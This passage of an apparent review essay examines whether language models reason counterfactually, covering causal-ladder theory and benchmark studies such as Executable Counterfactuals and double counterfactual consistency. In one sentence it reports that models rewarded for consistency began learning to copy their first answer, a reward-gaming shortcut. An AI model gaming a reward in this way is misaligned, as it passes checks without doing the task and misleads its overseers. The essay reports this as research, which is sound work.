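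| | Viewpoint, English | Viewpoint, Arabic | After events, English | After events, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4 | 36.0 | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.4 | 23.1 | 56.9 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 14.2 | 14.0 | 65.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 28.7 | 26.0 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| People | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.3 | 37.6 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89 per cent of the simple English questions correctly but only about a quarter of those about viewpoint. In the languages where the comparison was meaningful, every model except the smallest, which struggled even with simple facts, scored less than half as high on viewpoint as on simple facts. Larger open models did no better in this respect.

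Three quite different models have exactly the same Arabic score for events, 29.8. This suggests that the differences between languages are more likely to come from a problem with the questions or the scoring than from the models failing to build the same representation of a room from every description. Some of the viewpoint scores also reflect guessing. Qwen2.5-7B got 90 per cent on yes-or-no questions about rotation in English, but 0 to 3 per cent in most other languages.

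The results for people make the models' low viewpoint scores hard to interpret. At least three native speakers of each language tried a sample of the questions without taking notes, and none answered a viewpoint question correctly. Pan and colleagues conclude that working memory limits both people and models when they have only text. This may be true of people, but a model can use attention to return to any word of the description, so its failures could have a different cause. The researchers also counted skipped questions as wrong, and a score of zero in eight languages suggests that people gave up or found the questions unclear. People certainly have some model of the rooms they live in, so failing these questions can't show that a language model lacks one.

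Reasoning step by step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's viewpoint score in English from about 10 to 43 per cent, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. DeepSeek had therefore encoded enough of the description to answer many more of these questions, but needed to write out intermediate steps to do so. Pan and colleagues plan to repeat the test and let both people and models use notes.

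## Whether the representations support counterfactual reasoning

A counterfactual question is about how a past event would have gone if one thing had been different, whereas a question about where a cup will be after a series of moves calls for a prediction. Suppose a cup fell off a desk and broke. Would it have broken if there had been a carpet? To answer, someone has to use the details of that fall, including how far the cup fell and how it landed, and imagine one difference. A model could represent cups, falls and carpets well enough to predict most stories about them and still fail to answer such questions.

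### Observation, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a 2012 comparison of countries, in which chocolate consumption correlated with the number of Nobel laureates per 10 million people at 0.79. The likely reason is that rich countries have more of both.

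In a simplified version of their example, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. A rich country eats a lot of chocolate if a second coin lands heads, and wins many prizes if a third coin lands heads. A poor country does neither. The three levels then give different questions:

- Observation: how likely is a country that eats a lot of chocolate to win many prizes? It must be rich, so the answer is 1/2.
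- Intervention: how likely is a country to win many prizes if somebody makes it eat a lot of chocolate? Chocolate doesn't make a country rich, so the answer is 1/4, the same as for any country.
- Counterfactual: if this particular country, which eats little chocolate and has won few prizes, had eaten a lot, would it have won many? It would not.

If X is chocolate and Y is prizes, the observational probability is P(Y = 1 | X = 1) and the interventional one is P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), where "do" means that somebody sets X from outside. A counterfactual probability combines what happened with what didn't:

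P(Y would have been 1 if X had been 1 | X = 0 and Y = 0)

### Why prediction is not enough

Suppose a coin toss decides whether each patient in a trial takes a pill (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Half the patients have a gene variant that nobody has measured (U = 1), and each patient either recovers (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0). Under one theory, the pill does nothing and only patients with the variant recover, so Y = U. Under the other, the pill cures patients without the variant and stops those with it from recovering, so Y = X xor U (1 if X and U differ, 0 if they match).

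| Pill (X) | Variant (U) | Recovery if the pill does nothing | Recovery if the pill helps some and harms others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under both theories, the recovery rate is 50% with or without the pill. The theories therefore imply the same observations, and the same results if a doctor gives the pill to everyone or to no one.

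Now take Anna, who didn't get the pill and didn't recover. To work out what would have happened if she had taken it, someone needs three steps:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances. On both theories, a patient who recovers without the pill has the variant, so Anna doesn't have it, and U = 0.
2. Change one thing. Set X to 1 and keep U at 0.
3. Recompute the outcome. If the pill does nothing, Y = 0 and Anna would still be ill. If it helps some and harms others, Y = 1 and she would have recovered.

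The taxi networks predicted turns almost perfectly without a good map, but perfect prediction would have required the correct map. In Anna's case, a network could predict the results of every possible trial as well as anyone can and still have no basis for choosing between the two answers. Data from more patients wouldn't help, and neither would the causal model that Richens and Everitt showed a robust agent must have, if that model covered only the pill and recovery.

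Doctors could settle the question by recording which patients have the gene variant and checking whether those without it recover when they take the pill. An article explaining how the pill works in the body could also be enough. So whether a language model can answer such questions depends partly on whether its training text describes the mechanism or the hidden circumstances, and writers often describe both.

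### Whether models only repeat causal statements

A theorem about Pearl's three levels shows that observations can't determine the effects of interventions without added causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues point out that text may contain those assumptions, so the theorem doesn't necessarily rule out causal knowledge in a program that only reads. Someone can learn that air gets colder with altitude by measuring temperatures on many mountains or by reading an encyclopedia, and a language model learns it the second way.

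Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact was in its training text and repeating it suits the training objective. On this view, language models are "causal parrots" that repeat other people's conclusions, including false ones. They admit that this would be extremely hard to prove, because it would require tracing the facts in the training text and showing that they are the best answers under the training objective. They tested only how well models answer causal questions.

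One set had 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten letters. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 45 per cent right. GPT-4 got them all right, but an earlier version of the paper was already public, so GPT-4 may have been trained on the questions.

A smaller set of 15 questions tests the conjecture better, because six of them were about invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of these six right and GPT-4 got all of them. GPT-4's two mistakes were on questions about real things, such as melting poles and rising seas, and Zečević and colleagues attribute them partly to outside information in GPT-4's answers. Fifteen questions is a tiny sample, but a model that could only recite causal facts should have failed on the invented words, because no training text could have included facts about what a Quab causes.

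GPT-4 probably learned the pattern of such chains from text, as a defender of the conjecture could point out. But a pattern that applies to causes the model has never read about is a general rule, and using such a rule is different from repeating a statement.

Zečević and colleagues also suggest that understanding a fact means having learned it from measurements rather than from reading the result. This standard is too strict. Nearly everyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from other people, and we don't usually say that they fail to understand it. A better test is whether someone can apply the fact to a new case.

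### Learning how to experiment from records

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct reply. It argues that a passive learner's data need not be purely observational. A drug trial report describes an intervention even if the reader took no part in the trial, and many people online explain what they changed and what happened next. Text also contains counterfactuals, such as "If I had left earlier, I would have caught the train". These are weaker evidence than trial reports, because the writer never observed the other outcome.

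Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner can learn how to experiment from records of experiments alone. They trained a small network on an expert's actions on five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every time. The expert set each variable in turn, saw how the others changed, and then chose the action that would most increase a target variable. In all the training records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly.

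The network then acted for itself in systems where D was the main influence on E or part of the main path to it. It ran the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than those made by simple rules such as repeating whatever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations. The network did need to experiment during the test, since observing the variables wasn't enough.

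This network learned from numbers, but the researchers also tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described a game to it in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. A player earns a reward for picking the object that is unique in one of these properties, but doesn't know which property counts. The player can change an object to make it unique in shape, for example, and see whether picking it earns a reward. In the last round, each object is unique in a different property, and the player must choose one.

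The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the properties ever mattered, and the test game used the remaining one. Chinchilla chose correctly in the test game only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best for the two familiar properties. The experiment therefore shows what a model can do with a carefully prepared prompt, but provides little evidence of what it would do without one.

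These results are good evidence against the claim that a passive learner can never get beyond correlations. They don't extend to counterfactuals, because the expert's method discovers only the effects of interventions. In the trial, as long as the gene stayed hidden, no amount of experimenting with the pill would reveal what would have happened to Anna.

### Programs with a hidden number

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that most tests of counterfactual reasoning in language models leave out the step of inferring hidden circumstances. If a question gives all the relevant facts, a model can ignore what happened and solve the changed version as a new problem. They therefore wrote short computer programs that depend on a number the model can't see.

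One of their programs takes a number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8:

- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, the result is x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, the result is r × x.
- Otherwise, the result is r − x.

Suppose a program returned −4 when x was 10, and we want to know what it would have returned in that same run if x had been 20. Since r − 10 = −4, r must have been 6. Keeping r at 6 and changing x to 20 gives 6 × 20 = 120. Rerunning the program with a new r wouldn't answer the question, because the result could differ. For example, an r of 3 would give 23.

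For comparison, each question also has an interventional version that reveals r, so the model only has to calculate. Any difference in accuracy between the two versions should come from having to infer r. In some programs, several values of r fit what happened, and the model has to list every possible answer. The table shows how often models got the full answer exactly right on the counterfactual versions.

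| Model | Short if-else programs | Longer if-else programs | Three hidden numbers | Programs with while loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 28.2% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on worked solutions | 59.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement | 67.8% | 58.3% | 36.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 32.9% | 41.7% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 46.9% |
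| QwQ-32B | 54.9% | 73.0% | 41.3% | 58.5% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 90.2% | 42.3% | 74.4% |

QwQ-32B and o4-mini, which write out long reasoning before they answer, were nearly perfect on the interventional versions. Their exact-answer accuracy on counterfactuals fell below half only for the programs with three hidden numbers, although Vashishtha and colleagues say it was below half on counterfactuals in general. o4-mini was right 90 per cent of the time on the longer if-else programs, so it can carry out all three steps. Models without this kind of reasoning did far worse on while loops, mostly scoring below 10 per cent, although they could exceed 70 per cent when the question revealed the hidden number.

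The gap between the two versions doesn't measure counterfactual reasoning alone, because working backwards from a result to three hidden numbers takes much more calculation than running the program forwards, for a person as well as a model. A third version that asked only for the hidden numbers, with no "what if", would show how much of the gap comes from the extra calculation.

Some of the models' written reasoning suggests a poor method. One model skipped the inference and assumed that r was 3 because the problem would otherwise be too complex. The researchers also count it as a failure when a model tries every possible value of r, but this is a valid, if slow, way to find r when there are only a few possibilities. In o4-mini's ratings of the reasoning, larger Qwen2.5 models calculated more accurately than smaller ones but were no better at following the three steps.

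The two trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B practised only on short if-else programs. One imitated a stronger model's worked solutions and improved a lot on similar programs, but not on while loops. The other learned by reinforcement, trying to solve the problems and receiving a reward for correct answers. It improved on every type of program and on word problems, such as working out the cost of an office party with an undisclosed fee. Nobody showed it how to solve the problems, so it probably already had most of the necessary skills and learned when to use them, though the experiment can't rule out that it also learned new ones.

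### Changing a question and changing it back

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A model answers a question, changes something in it and answers the new version, then reverses the change and answers again. The test measures how often the first and last answers agree, which they call double counterfactual consistency.

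For example, a model might be asked how many eggs there are in three boxes of four, and answer 12. It then changes the question so that each box holds six eggs, and answers 18. When it changes the number back to four, it should answer 12 again. A model that answered 13 both times for boxes of four would also pass, because the test is meant to separate the ability to follow changes from the ability to get the original question right.

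Lin and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen3 families on three sets of problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent. Lin and colleagues think the models had memorised many of the answers and so did well without following the causal structure of the problems. On CruxEval, a set of problems about short Python programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. Both scores were low on MATH, a set of competition problems.

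Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the test also requires the model to invent a change and then reverse it. In one example, Phi-4 failed because it reversed its own change incorrectly. Lin and colleagues count this as a failure of causal reasoning, though it could also be a failure to write a good question. A model can also pass despite a wrong answer, as when it answers 12, 20 and 12 to the questions about eggs and the 20 is wrong. Because its first answer is available when it writes the last one, the model could copy the 12. When the researchers used consistency as a reward in training, they had to stop early to keep the models from learning this shortcut.

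They also used the test as a filter, making each model try again until its first and last answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This generally raised accuracy on school mathematics problems with an added "what if" condition, but on altered programs only the Llama models improved. The questions don't hide any circumstances that the model has to infer from an outcome, so by the definition in *Executable Counterfactuals* this is a test of interventions.

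### Open-ended "what if" questions

People usually ask counterfactual questions about history or everyday life, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become widespread. Nobody can check the answers to these by rerunning a program. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions from websites including Quora and an alternate-history forum. They used six models, some much newer than those in the other studies.

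These questions have no single right answer, so Wang and colleagues scored the explanations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 split each answer into claims and listed the causal links between them. The process score is the percentage of these links that the answer itself supports, so if the judge accepts 13 of an answer's 20 links, the answer scores 65. For the rubric score, GPT-5.4 rated each answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The final score is the average of the two.

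The table compares the final scores with the same models' accuracy on two older tests, CounterBench and IfQA. CounterBench contains formal questions about stated causal rules, and IfQA contains questions with a false premise and a short answer.

| Model | Open-ended questions | CounterBench | IfQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 80.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 78.3% | 90.0% |
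| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 76.7% | 93.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 80.0% | 89.7% |

Models have clearly improved on CounterBench. According to Lin and colleagues, models performed close to chance when the test came out in 2025, and all six models in the table now score well above chance. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's latest model, so the table may understate what current systems can do.

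The scores on the open-ended questions are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning, but they don't give scores for answers written by people, so nobody can tell whether 65 is poor. The process score is also strict, because the judge had to reject any link that relied on general knowledge. An answer could lose points for leaving out a step that every reader would fill in. A false answer could also score well if it was well argued, because the score measures only whether the answer supports its own links.

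The scoring seems fairly reliable. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge, the models ranked in the same order and their scores changed by 0.6 points on average. The final scores correlated at 0.83 with human ratings, compared with 0.94 between human raters.

Scores on the open-ended questions may mainly reflect knowledge and thorough writing, though six models are too few for a firm conclusion. The models' ranking on these questions had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on a general index of AI ability, compared with only 0.37 for their ranking on CounterBench. The models did better on scientific questions than on historical and social ones, perhaps because scientific causes are better understood or because textbooks explain them more fully.

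Wang and colleagues also classified the errors in answers that scored below 60. The most common was a missing or unsupported causal step, which affected 49 per cent of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60 to 70 per cent of the other models'. GPT-5.5 departed from the premise in 15 per cent of its weak answers, and the other models did so in 30 to 39 per cent of theirs.

### Missing information and unused information

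A model can answer a counterfactual wrongly for several reasons. In the earlier example of Rome at Oslo's latitude, suppose a model answers that the shortest day would last nine hours, when the correct answer is six. It may lack Oslo's latitude or the rule relating latitude to day length. It may also have both but fail to use them, answering nine because that is the familiar figure for Rome.

Wang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* and *If Pigs Could Fly*, as evidence that models often return to real-world assumptions when a premise contradicts what they have learned. Answers that depart from the premise fit this pattern, but a model could also depart from a premise because it lost track of it in a long answer or because the premise was unclear. Lin and colleagues give the example "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is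 6 divisible by 2?" A model that says yes may have ignored the premise, or it may have kept the meaning of "6", which makes the premise impossible to accept consistently.

Rewording a question can help show whether a model already had the information needed to answer it. Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and it said the metal is heavier. They then presented this answer as what most people say, followed by "but in reality", and GPT-3 completed the sentence by saying that the two weigh the same. The new wording hinted that the usual answer was wrong but didn't give the right one, so GPT-3 must have had that information and not used it the first time. This was a trick question, not a counterfactual, but the same method would work for Rome.

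The paired programs also help narrow down why a model fails. If a model gets the right result when the question reveals r, it can follow the program's rules, so its failure on the counterfactual version must come from inferring r or from combining r with the change. The pairs can't show whether the model failed to infer r or inferred it and then didn't use it.

These tests all measure what models write. To find out whether the representations support counterfactual reasoning, researchers would have to look at activations, and there is little evidence of that kind. The closest results come from interventions on the Othello network, which learned from game moves, and on BART and T5, which learned from text. The models mostly continued as if the altered board or beaker contents were real, so they could compute what follows from a state that never occurred. But the researchers made these changes,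 whereas a model answering a counterfactual question has to make the change itself while keeping everything it has inferred about the real case.

The programs with a hidden number would allow a direct test. After a model reads that the program ran with x = 10 and gave −4, a probe could check whether the model's activations represent the hidden number r as 6. If they do and the model still gets the counterfactual wrong, it is failing to use the information. A researcher could also change the represented value to 7. If the model uses that value, its answer for x = 20 should change from 120 to 140.
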